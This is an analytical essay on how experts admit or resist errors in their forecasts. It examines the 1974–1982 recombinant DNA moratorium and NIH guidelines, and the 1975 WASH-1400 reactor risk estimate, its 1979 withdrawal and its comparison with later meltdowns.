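The Loss-of-Confidence Project offers evidence that people notice their errors and keep them to themselves. Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited psychologists to say publicly which of their own published findings they no longer believed, and *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) contains 13 such statements. In an accompanying survey of 316 researchers from several disciplines, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but few had said so publicly. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share could be well below 44%, but private doubt would still be more common than public correction.

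Tetlock's study provides evidence that experts can sincerely fail to see their errors. He had promised them anonymity, so they had little reputation to protect, yet they still defended their forecasts. They also showed hindsight bias, remembering their original odds as closer to what had happened than they were, and they remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. In Tetlock's earlier paper, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, experts read about imaginary new discoveries that were randomly varied to favour one side or the other. They examined the research closely only when it went against their views. An expert who reads this way can make failed forecasts throughout her career without ever accepting the evidence against her views as sound.

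Forecasters have different private incentives, which give readers different reasons for suspicion. Financial incentives are the easiest to trace. An analyst who lowers her forecast for a technology her fund has invested in loses reputation and reduces the value of the fund's shares, while a consultant who sells protection against a danger has a financial reason to keep predicting harm. Officials who admit an error may lose their post or expose their agency to legal claims, and they may be unable to speak even when they want to. Commentators can be just as constrained by their audiences, since readers who want their side's views confirmed have no use for a correction. In a passage quoted in From the Heart of Europe's *Everyone’s an Expert*, the critic Louis Menand describes pundits as dealing in "solidarity" goods, meaning predictions that make their own side feel good.

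Loyalty to a movement can keep people from admitting an error even when they earn nothing from the movement. A campaigner may privately accept that a warning was exaggerated but fear that saying so will help opponents they consider wrong about everything else. An enthusiast for the technology can reason the same way about an exaggerated promise. Both may believe that staying silent about a small error serves the truth overall, but their silence makes it harder for colleagues to find out which parts of their shared case are weak.

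Raising the stakes is one way to separate the two explanations. Caplan describes an experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini in which people who had taken a vocabulary test chose between winning if they scored in the top half and winning through a 50% lottery. When the test was unfamiliar, they switched from overconfidence to underconfidence, and the effect was significant when the $10 prize was real but weak when it was imaginary. Caplan concluded that Tetlock's experts would also have moderated their claims if they had had to bet, and gave this a 75% probability. Vocabulary tests are very different from geopolitical forecasts, but if someone gives less confident odds once money is involved, at least part of their earlier confidence was for show.

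Showing people their own dated forecast is an easier test to run. It removes the excuse of a faulty memory and gives a forecaster who hadn't noticed the error a chance to correct it. One who responds with a new defence may still be sincere. Tetlock reports that when experts in the later tournaments knew their accuracy would soon be compared with that of their ideological rivals, even the most opinionated hedgehogs became more cautious. Public scoring puts pressure on the losers to admit their mistakes, though they can still say that the questions were trivial.

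## Genetic engineering: the fears of 1974 and the relaxed rules that followed

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain genetic engineering experiments because they might be dangerous. Within five years several of the eleven said the danger had been exaggerated, and by 1982 the US government had lifted most of the restrictions that followed their appeal. Unlike most people who warn about a technology, the biologists were delaying their own work. Experiments could also test some of their fears.

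Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms at particular points with enzymes and joining the pieces. They then put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece each time it divides.

The experiments usually used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologists worried that a harmless strain might acquire genes from a tumour virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, then leave the laboratory in a worker's intestines and spread. Time's *Doomsday* described the worst case as a "cancer time bomb" in the gut.

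### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. A further step would have put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In June, Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) through most of the controversy, quotes Pollack in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) as calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and shelved the *E. coli* step that autumn.

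There was already some evidence about SV40's effects on people, because manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some lots contained the virus. About 100 scientists reviewed the subject in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The available data on several million vaccinated people showed no change in the rate or type of cancer. This was reassuring but not decisive, since cancers can take decades to appear and nobody had yet made a thorough search. One participant said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for controlling cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that he could not accept them so easily.

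Meanwhile the technique became much easier. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, where it made the bacteria resistant to two antibiotics. Scientists who heard about this at a conference that summer wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee's letter asked researchers to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply by itself. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

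The letter gave no probability. Berg told Discover that the group had concluded "we didn't really know if there is any danger" and that a pause was the only honest course. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) points out that supporters of the pause need not have thought danger more likely than not, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions.

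Nobody can therefore score the warning for accuracy. The later finding that the experiments were safe hardly counts against a signer who thought serious danger was possible but unlikely. To show that the signers judged badly, a critic has to point to something they could have known in 1974.

### Asilomar and the rules of 1976

About 150 scientists, 90 of them American, returned to Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. A working group on plasmids presented a long and very cautious scheme for classifying experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British authority on intestinal infections, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most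 laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called for the moratorium to end without the restrictions the plasmid group wanted. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, another organiser, asked whether anyone believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. The question was effective, but no laboratory work of any kind could meet that standard.

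On the third evening, lawyers warned the participants about liability and government control, which made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning an overwhelming majority voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The most persistent advocate of more caution was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, who had refused to sign his working group's report because he wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers. A day later the group partly accepted his position.

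The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (P1 to P4) for the laboratory and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3) for the bacterium. The table draws on Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

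| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air flows inward throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, airlocks, and showers on the way out |
| EK1 | The ordinary K-12 strain, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
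| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

Under the EK2 standard, about 10,000 of the roughly one trillion bacteria in a litre of dense culture would survive a spill. Biological containment therefore made a lasting escape much less likely but did not rule it out, and the guidelines combined it with physical barriers.

### The Falmouth review

In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become an epidemic organism. Talbot reports their consensus that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. This was plausible because causing an epidemic takes many genes working together. A bacterium has to colonise the gut, withstand the body's defences, do damage and pass from person to person. K-12 had been living in laboratories since the 1920s and colonised people poorly, and an insertion typically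 added at most one gene to the thousands it already had.

Much of this was known before 1977, and the workshop was meant to bring together old and new information. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had lacked advice from experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely an epidemic form of K-12 was. Anderson had made the same complaint at Asilomar in 1975, though his manner won him few friends. Fredrickson says the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months of their appearance.

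The Falmouth consensus covered only K-12 and left open whether K-12 might transfer its foreign genes to hardier bacteria before it died. Some later tests were less reassuring than the sponsors had hoped. Weakened strains survived in human volunteers better than their designers had predicted, and the early studies of gene transfer left out anaerobic bacteria, which make up most of the gut's population.

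### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH directly tested the fear that bacteria could deliver a tumour virus to an animal. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40, because it infects mice at very low doses and leaves antibodies in the blood, so even a mild infection would show up. In a maximum-containment laboratory, their team put the virus's DNA into E. coli K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection.

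The team first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was without any bacteria. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than whole virus, though 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms could still start an infection. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities, at least a thousand times the infective dose by injection, did not become infected.

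Tests with the bacteria gave similar results. Mice stayed uninfected after swallowing or being injected with live K-12 carrying a single copy of the viral genome. But when the researchers joined two copies end to end and injected the purified recombinant DNA, some mice became infected. A mouse cell can release a complete genome from the double copy, but not from a single copy, which is cut open where it joins the bacterial DNA.

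Supporters of looser rules concluded that a cloned tumour virus was far less dangerous than the original, which laboratories already handled. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the results did not justify such confidence, partly because of the infections from double copies. Supporters were comparing the recombinant DNA with ordinary polyoma, which was much more potent, while critics saw a new hazard because they were comparing it with ordinary *E. coli*, which carries no mouse virus. The comparison with polyoma seems the better guide to a laboratory worker's risk, because an accident was much more likely to involve swallowing bacteria than injecting purified DNA.

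Counting healthy mice could not settle the matter alone. If a hundred mice swallow a bacterium with a true infection rate of 3%, there is still about a one in twenty chance that none becomes infected, and 3% is a high rate for an organism that might spread through a population. The reassurance came mainly from the huge difference in dose between swallowing and injection. A test of one virus in one weakened bacterium and one species also could not reveal much about toxin genes, antibiotic resistance or hardier host bacteria.

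The controversy also delayed the test. Opponents sued to block it in May 1977, and the court did not rule for the government until March 1978. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". This was a flaw in the policy, because a precaution that prevents researchers from measuring a danger can stay in place simply because nobody can show it is unnecessary.

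### How the restrictions came off

The 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and they hardly changed for two and a half years. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 alone, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The NIH published a revised text in July 1978, mailed the 136-page document to more than 2,500 people and received 170 replies. Changes came quickly after that, according to Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

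| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | The NIH lowers containment levels in general, exempts the experiments it considers least hazardous and creates a procedure for further revision |
| January 1980 | It lowers physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and many researchers now need only notify a local committee |
| November 1980 | It lowers containment for additional host cells and eases notification again |
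| July 1981 | It exempts research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | It simplifies the rules but keeps them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The exemption of July 1981 freed the studies that used K-12, about 80% of the research. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, wanted to go further and, with Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory.

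Critics of the K-12 exemption thought the committee was moving too fast. In 1979 they complained that important questions from Falmouth remained unanswered, and predicted that one exemption would create pressure for others in riskier systems. The changes of 1980 and 1981 showed that they were right about the pressure, but the harm they feared did not follow.

Others objected to what the scientists had left out from the start. At Asilomar, the activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, later complained that the conference had considered only experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and possible misuse. The organisers had deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. In June 1982 the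 advisory committee also declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines, reasoning that the international convention of 1972 already covered it. Krimsky's criticism still applies despite the good safety record, because that record concerns laboratory accidents and provides little evidence about deliberate misuse.

### Who said they had been wrong

Berg was among the most explicit about having changed his mind. In a letter to Senator Harrison Schmitt, he wrote that his early concerns "have long been dissipated", and he credited four years of data, discussions and experience (Berg, 1979). He still defended the 1974 letter, writing that its signers had not been convinced of imminent disaster but believed that someone should examine the issue "before, not after, proceeding full-speed ahead".

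This could be a belief-system defence, since a forecaster whose warning fails can always say that she was only raising a question. But the record supports Berg. The 1974 letter described the hazards as potential and called for a conference and a programme to evaluate them. Berg also said plainly that he now thought the danger much smaller, which people using such defences usually avoid saying.

By early 1978, other signers had reached the same view and were drafting a public statement that called their earlier fears exaggerated, citing more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm. Daniel Nathans agreed in a letter to Berg that it was time to speak publicly, but Nathans (1978) also questioned whether two of the draft's claims exaggerated the benefits of the research. He asked what "radical alteration" it had brought to the understanding of genes in disease, and whether anyone had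 really isolated the gene for the hormone somatostatin.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama changed his position more than most. In August 1974 he sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter restrictions and promised to stop some of his own experiments. He then developed weakened strains of K-12, and Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that in April 1977 he wrote to the NIH director with evidence for looser rules. This is a strong example of a justified revision, because he had studied the organism closely in the meantime and could explain what he had learned.

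Watson's change of mind came earlier and is harder to assess. He signed the letter in July 1974 but opposed its policy by February 1975. As the dispute spread to legislators and activists, he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of", according to Distillations. The remark implies that he and the other signers should have known better at the time, not just that the danger turned out to be small.

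Watson turned out to be closer to the truth in 1975 than the majority. But accounts of the meeting record no new evidence in reply to Singer's question, and the Falmouth review and the polyoma experiments had not yet taken place. He may have concluded that his first judgment was poor, which is a legitimate reason to abandon it but gave the other participants little reason to follow him.

Forecasters often have something to lose by admitting an error, but these scientists stood to gain easier experiments, fewer committees and protection from the bills before Congress. Berg wrote his letter to oppose legislation, and said in it that society had more to fear from government intrusion than from the research. Outsiders therefore had reason to discount the retractions somewhat. The infection specialists' judgment deserved more weight, as did the feeding tests, whose results did not depend on what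 anyone hoped to find.

### Did the precautions prevent anything?

No accident occurred while the strict rules were in force, but that would be expected whether the rules worked or there was nothing to prevent. The period after they were relaxed is more informative. Talbot writes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Research continued to expand after the 1981 exemption, and no epidemic followed. If containment had been holding back a serious danger from K-12, some sign of it should have appeared.

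Tests of the weakened strains support the same conclusion. The bacteria were hardier than the rules assumed, so biological containment was weaker than intended, yet no harm resulted. Biologists also learned that DNA moves between species in nature more often than they had realised in 1975, which made laboratory combinations look less novel. For ordinary work with K-12, then, the hazard was either absent or too small to detect, and the lack of harm was not due to the warning.

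That conclusion should not extend to every experiment on the 1974 list. Regulators first exempted the work that looked safest and kept restrictions on some riskier work, such as cloning genes for potent toxins. The good record of the exempted work is poor evidence of what would have happened if the riskier work had also been unrestricted.

If the danger had been real, the rules might not have been enough. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance. The precautions would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month. The Asilomar measures would have helped against a moderate hazard but done almost nothing against the most extreme one, unless the scientists had been willing to stop altogether.

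The precautions also improved laboratory safety, which Berg and the geneticist George Church both named as one of Asilomar's most important results. Biochemists moving into the field often had little training with microbes, and some transferred cultures by sucking them into a glass tube with only a cotton plug to protect the mouth. But Berg also complained of months of review before an experiment could start, and of colleagues leaving for foreign laboratories. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the advisory committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee set the research back by two or three years at most. He considers the caution prudent because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm.

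Fredrickson argues that a fair judgment of Asilomar must exclude both the later absence of accidents and the later benefits of the technology. That is the right rule, and by it the 1974 pause was a good decision, because it was short, covered a limited set of experiments, and came with a plan for finding out more. The 1976 guidelines were weaker, even judged by what was known at the time. The drafters could have consulted more specialists in infection, as Anderson's challenge suggested, and set a date for review.

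Historians were still revising the story in 2025, fifty years after the conference. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) reconstructs the experiment that Mertz gave up. By the time she left for Cold Spring Harbor in June 1971, she had isolated a plasmid carrying bacterial genes and shown that its purified DNA could be put back into *E. coli*. She was therefore close to cloning foreign genes two years before Boyer and Cohen succeeded, and, as a graduate student, she was among those who lost out because of the caution. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the plan. This strengthens Krimsky's complaint, since commercialization, which the conference left off its agenda, was already beginning.

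In February 2025, scientists, policy specialists and others met again at Asilomar. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory.

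## Nuclear reactors: the 1975 estimate of accident risk and its revision

Biologists could test some of their fears about recombinant DNA by feeding bacteria to mice, but nobody could run a comparable test on power reactors. There was also too little operating experience to show how likely a core was to melt. By 1975 American commercial reactors had accumulated about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a melted core. Even if the annual risk per reactor had been as high as 1 in 1,000, there was an 82% chance that no core would have melted in that time. Engineers therefore had to calculate the risk.

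The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a US agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of the risk of reactor accidents in 1972. In 1957 its experts had estimated how much damage a large accident could do, but they had not thought they could say how likely one was. The AEC now needed to advise Congress on the law governing the industry's liability for accidents. Some officials also hoped to prove to the public that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by Tom Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes an AEC adviser, Stephen Hanauer, who had doubts before the work began: "Do we dare undertake such a study". Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on the study for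 three years. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published Rasmussen's final report that October as WASH-1400.

### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. Unless pumps remove this heat, the fuel melts and radioactive material may eventually escape the building. Rasmussen's team therefore had to estimate the probability that cooling would fail.

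The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used two kinds of diagram to estimate accident risk. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a leaking pipe, and branches forward in time according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward through its possible causes. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree. As the study explains, engineers can combine known failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves with rates of human error to estimate the risk of a failure that has never happened.

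Suppose a reactor has a 1% chance each year of springing a leak, and two emergency pumps, either of which can replace the lost water. The fault tree for each pump has three causes of failure: a broken motor (0.4%), a valve that someone left shut (0.3%) and a loss of electricity (0.3%). Any of them is enough to stop the pump, so the chances add up to about 1%. The event tree has three steps, and the core melts only if all three go badly:

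| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The pipe leaks | 0.01 per year |
| The first pump fails | 0.01 |
| The second pump fails | 0.01 |
| All three happen | 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000 per year |

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose both pumps get their electricity from the same cable, which has a 0.3% chance of failing. If it fails, both pumps stop. If the cable works, each pump has a 0.7% chance of failing for its own reasons, and both do so about 0.005% of the time. The chance of losing both pumps after a leak is therefore about 0.305%, not 0.01%, and the risk of a melt rises to about 1 in 33,000 per year. Engineers who tested the pumps one at a time would not detect the change, because each pump is as reliable as before.

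An outside event can cause a larger error in the calculation. If an earthquake with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would both break the pipe and cut the cable, the earthquake alone would be a hundred times as likely as the original accident. The total risk would be about 1 in 7,700.

### One chance in 20,000

Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980 would together have a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. They thought the most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million in property damage, not counting the plant. They worked through 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and nearby population to estimate the worse cases.

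In the executive summary, they compared the results with other dangers in the United States:

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

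The table showed matching risks from reactors and meteorites, but it counted only deaths soon after the accident. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. With 100 reactors, such an accident would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, a hundred times the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people.

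The team said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, so the true core-melt rate might be from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. It also warned against multiplying the rate by the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because later designs would probably be safer.

### The Lewis review

In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its summary, the NRC asked seven experts to review it. The group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given workers too little credit for improvising in an emergency,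 which raised the estimate, but had also dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which lowered it. The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds, a factor of five, were "greatly understated", and they declined to suggest a better figure.

The reviewers' clearest example concerned the control rods that stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and knew that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affected all the rods, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. The team used the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, 500 times higher, and nothing in the evidence favoured one average over the other.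 The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They also criticised the team for applying its detailed studies of two reactors, one of each main American type, to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut its calculated risk from one kind of accident tenfold, but many other reactors lacked this feature.

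A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already exposed the problem of shared causes. It disabled safety systems that were supposed to back one another up, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. Workers improvised and saved the reactor. Rasmussen's team had not treated fire as an important way for an accident to begin. In an appendix written after the fire, they estimated a 1 in 300 chance that it would have melted the core. Part of the calculation treated the loss of the last four relief valves, after five and a half hours, as a random breakdown, although the valves had run out of compressed air. The reviewers remarked that by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

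Some reviewers thought that overlooked accidents would raise the estimate by a small multiple at most. Another, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, questioned whether any such calculation could show with high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, disagreed with the reviewers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study's figures were most likely quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by less than a factor of four. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed with the main criticism, that the study had understated its uncertainty.

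### The withdrawal of January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In the policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In 1975 it had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". The Commission also told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, and to check which past decisions had relied on the study's numbers.

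The revision was justified. The Commission named the errors that had persuaded it, and the review had given it reason to be less certain of the estimate but not to raise or lower it. The Commission also acted before an accident forced it to. Institutions, like individual forecasters, can lose standing by admitting a mistake, and Wellock calls the episode a public humiliation.

The staff seem to have taken the statement as a rejection of the method too, though the Commission had said it supported wider use of risk assessment. Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

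### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactivity.

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not acting on this finding. The accident proved both groups right. It was also consistent with the Rasmussen team's forecast that most meltdowns would do little harm to people outside the plant.

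The accident at Three Mile Island was evidence that the study's estimate of how often reactor cores would melt was too low. American reactors had by then run for perhaps 400 reactor-years. At the study's rate of 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was only 2%, and at 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was about 10%. At 1 in 2,000 it was 18%, nine times as high as at the study's own rate. The study's damage figure also proved a poor guide to what an accident would cost, because it excluded damage to the plant itself. That damage made up most of the loss at Three Mile Island, where the clean-up alone cost about $1 billion.

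The reviewers were also mistaken in thinking that the study had quite likely underrated how much operators would help during an accident. They had acknowledged that operators might also make matters much worse, as operators did at Three Mile Island.

Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the method came back into use. In 1989 the NRC published a draft reassessment of five plants to replace the 1975 work. This time it addressed one of Lewis's main complaints by commissioning a peer review before relying on the results.

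### Predicted and observed melts

The estimate of 1 in 20,000 can now be compared with far more operating experience. Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world* lists 92 operating and 41 closed reactors in the United States at the end of 2025. If the operating reactors average about 43 years old and the closed ones ran for an average of about 20 years, the total is roughly 4,800 reactor-years. Worldwide, the ages of operating reactors in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Age Distribution* add up to about 13,400 reactor-years. Figures from the German safety organisation GRS, 415 reactors averaging about 32 years old, give nearly the same total. Including more than 200 closed reactors brings the world total to nearly 20,000.

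| | Reactor-years | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Accidents with a melted core |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 4,800 | 0.24 | 1 |
| World | about 20,000 | 1 | 3, involving 5 reactors |

The American record provides little evidence for or against the estimate. Three Mile Island was the only melt in 4,800 reactor-years, which gives an observed rate about four times the estimate. But even if the estimate was exactly right, there was a 21% chance of at least one melt in that time. The record is compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 190,000 per reactor-year.

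The worldwide count also includes the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and the three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events, depending on whether Fukushima is one event or three. Three is the better total for judging the estimate, because a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting them separately would treat failures with a common cause as independent, the same error as with the shared cable. If the estimate was right, there was about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. This suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't show by how much.

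The count also depends on what qualifies as a melt. Fuel partly melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Most tallies leave these accidents out because the damage was limited and Rasmussen's team did not cover those reactor designs.

Large releases of radioactivity are stronger evidence that calculated risks have been too low. The 2012 paper counts two to four such releases, while the expected number at a rate of 1 per 100,000 reactor-years was 0.1. With the reactor-years accumulated to date, the expected number would be 0.2, and the chance of two separate accidents would still be less than 2%.

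Critics have long argued that the calculations tend to understate the risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaigning group, objects that plant risk studies assume ageing does no damage, although ageing materials had killed four workers. It says the studies also assume that reactor vessels cannot fail, although brittle metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close, and that workers make fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

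### Is it fair to pool reactors?

Defenders of the estimate can object that a world total combines very different kinds of reactor. Chernobyl's Soviet design used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and lacked a Western-style containment building. Rasmussen's team studied only American reactors that use ordinary water both for cooling and for sustaining the reaction. Reactors of that general type account for perhaps four-fifths of world experience, so the estimate implies about 0.8 core-melt accidents among them and a nearly one in five chance of two or more. There were two, at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some nuclear experts go further and consider each reactor too different from the rest for anyone to assign a risk to a particular plant.

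Leaving out Chernobyl is reasonable when judging whether the 1975 study was right about American reactors, and doing so removes much of the case against the study. The broader objection, that plants differ too much to be counted together, fails because forecasts about different things can still be tested for calibration. One can add up the risks that engineers calculated for each plant and compare the sum with the number of accidents. If engineers cannot assign a risk to a unique plant, their low estimates are as unusable as their high ones.

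Investigators can nearly always find something unusual about a wrecked plant, so anyone who excludes a reactor after an accident should be able to explain why it would have been excluded beforehand. Excluding Fukushima is especially hard to justify because its reactors belonged to the same General Electric family as Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants that Rasmussen's team studied in detail.

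A pooled rate is limited because it averages over decades in which reactors changed. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* finds that accidents and lesser incidents have become less frequent since the 1970s, so a rate based on the whole record may overstate the danger of a plant operating today. Rasmussen's team had predicted this when they warned against multiplying their figure for future reactors.

### After Fukushima

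In March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the power grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the plant's emergency generators. Lewis and colleagues had listed floods and tsunamis among the shared causes of failure in 1978. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that the usual calculations still assume that the events that start accidents are independent of the state of a reactor's protections. At Fukushima the earthquake led to the loss of both grid power and the backup.

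Regulators responded mainly by changing plants and revising assumptions about the hazards at each site. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare extra equipment to keep fuel cool during a long loss of power, and told them to re-examine their flood and earthquake risks. A higher flood estimate for one site can considerably change that plant's calculated risk. The NRC did not issue a new general accident rate to replace the one it had withdrawn its support for in 1979.

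Its guidelines have stayed at about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper that applies reactor risk methods to space habitats, stresses that these are not observed frequencies. They are standards for making decisions, so an accident cannot prove them wrong, though it can count against a plant's calculated risk.

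The same paper gives an example of how the calculations can be useful even when their totals are doubtful. Two independent backup units that each fail once in ten years, and take a week to repair, will be out of action together about once in 2,600 years. Cutting the repair time to a day reduces that to about once in 18,000 years. An engineer can conclude that faster repairs are worth paying for without trusting either number to be exact. The NRC's 1979 instructions allowed such comparisons.

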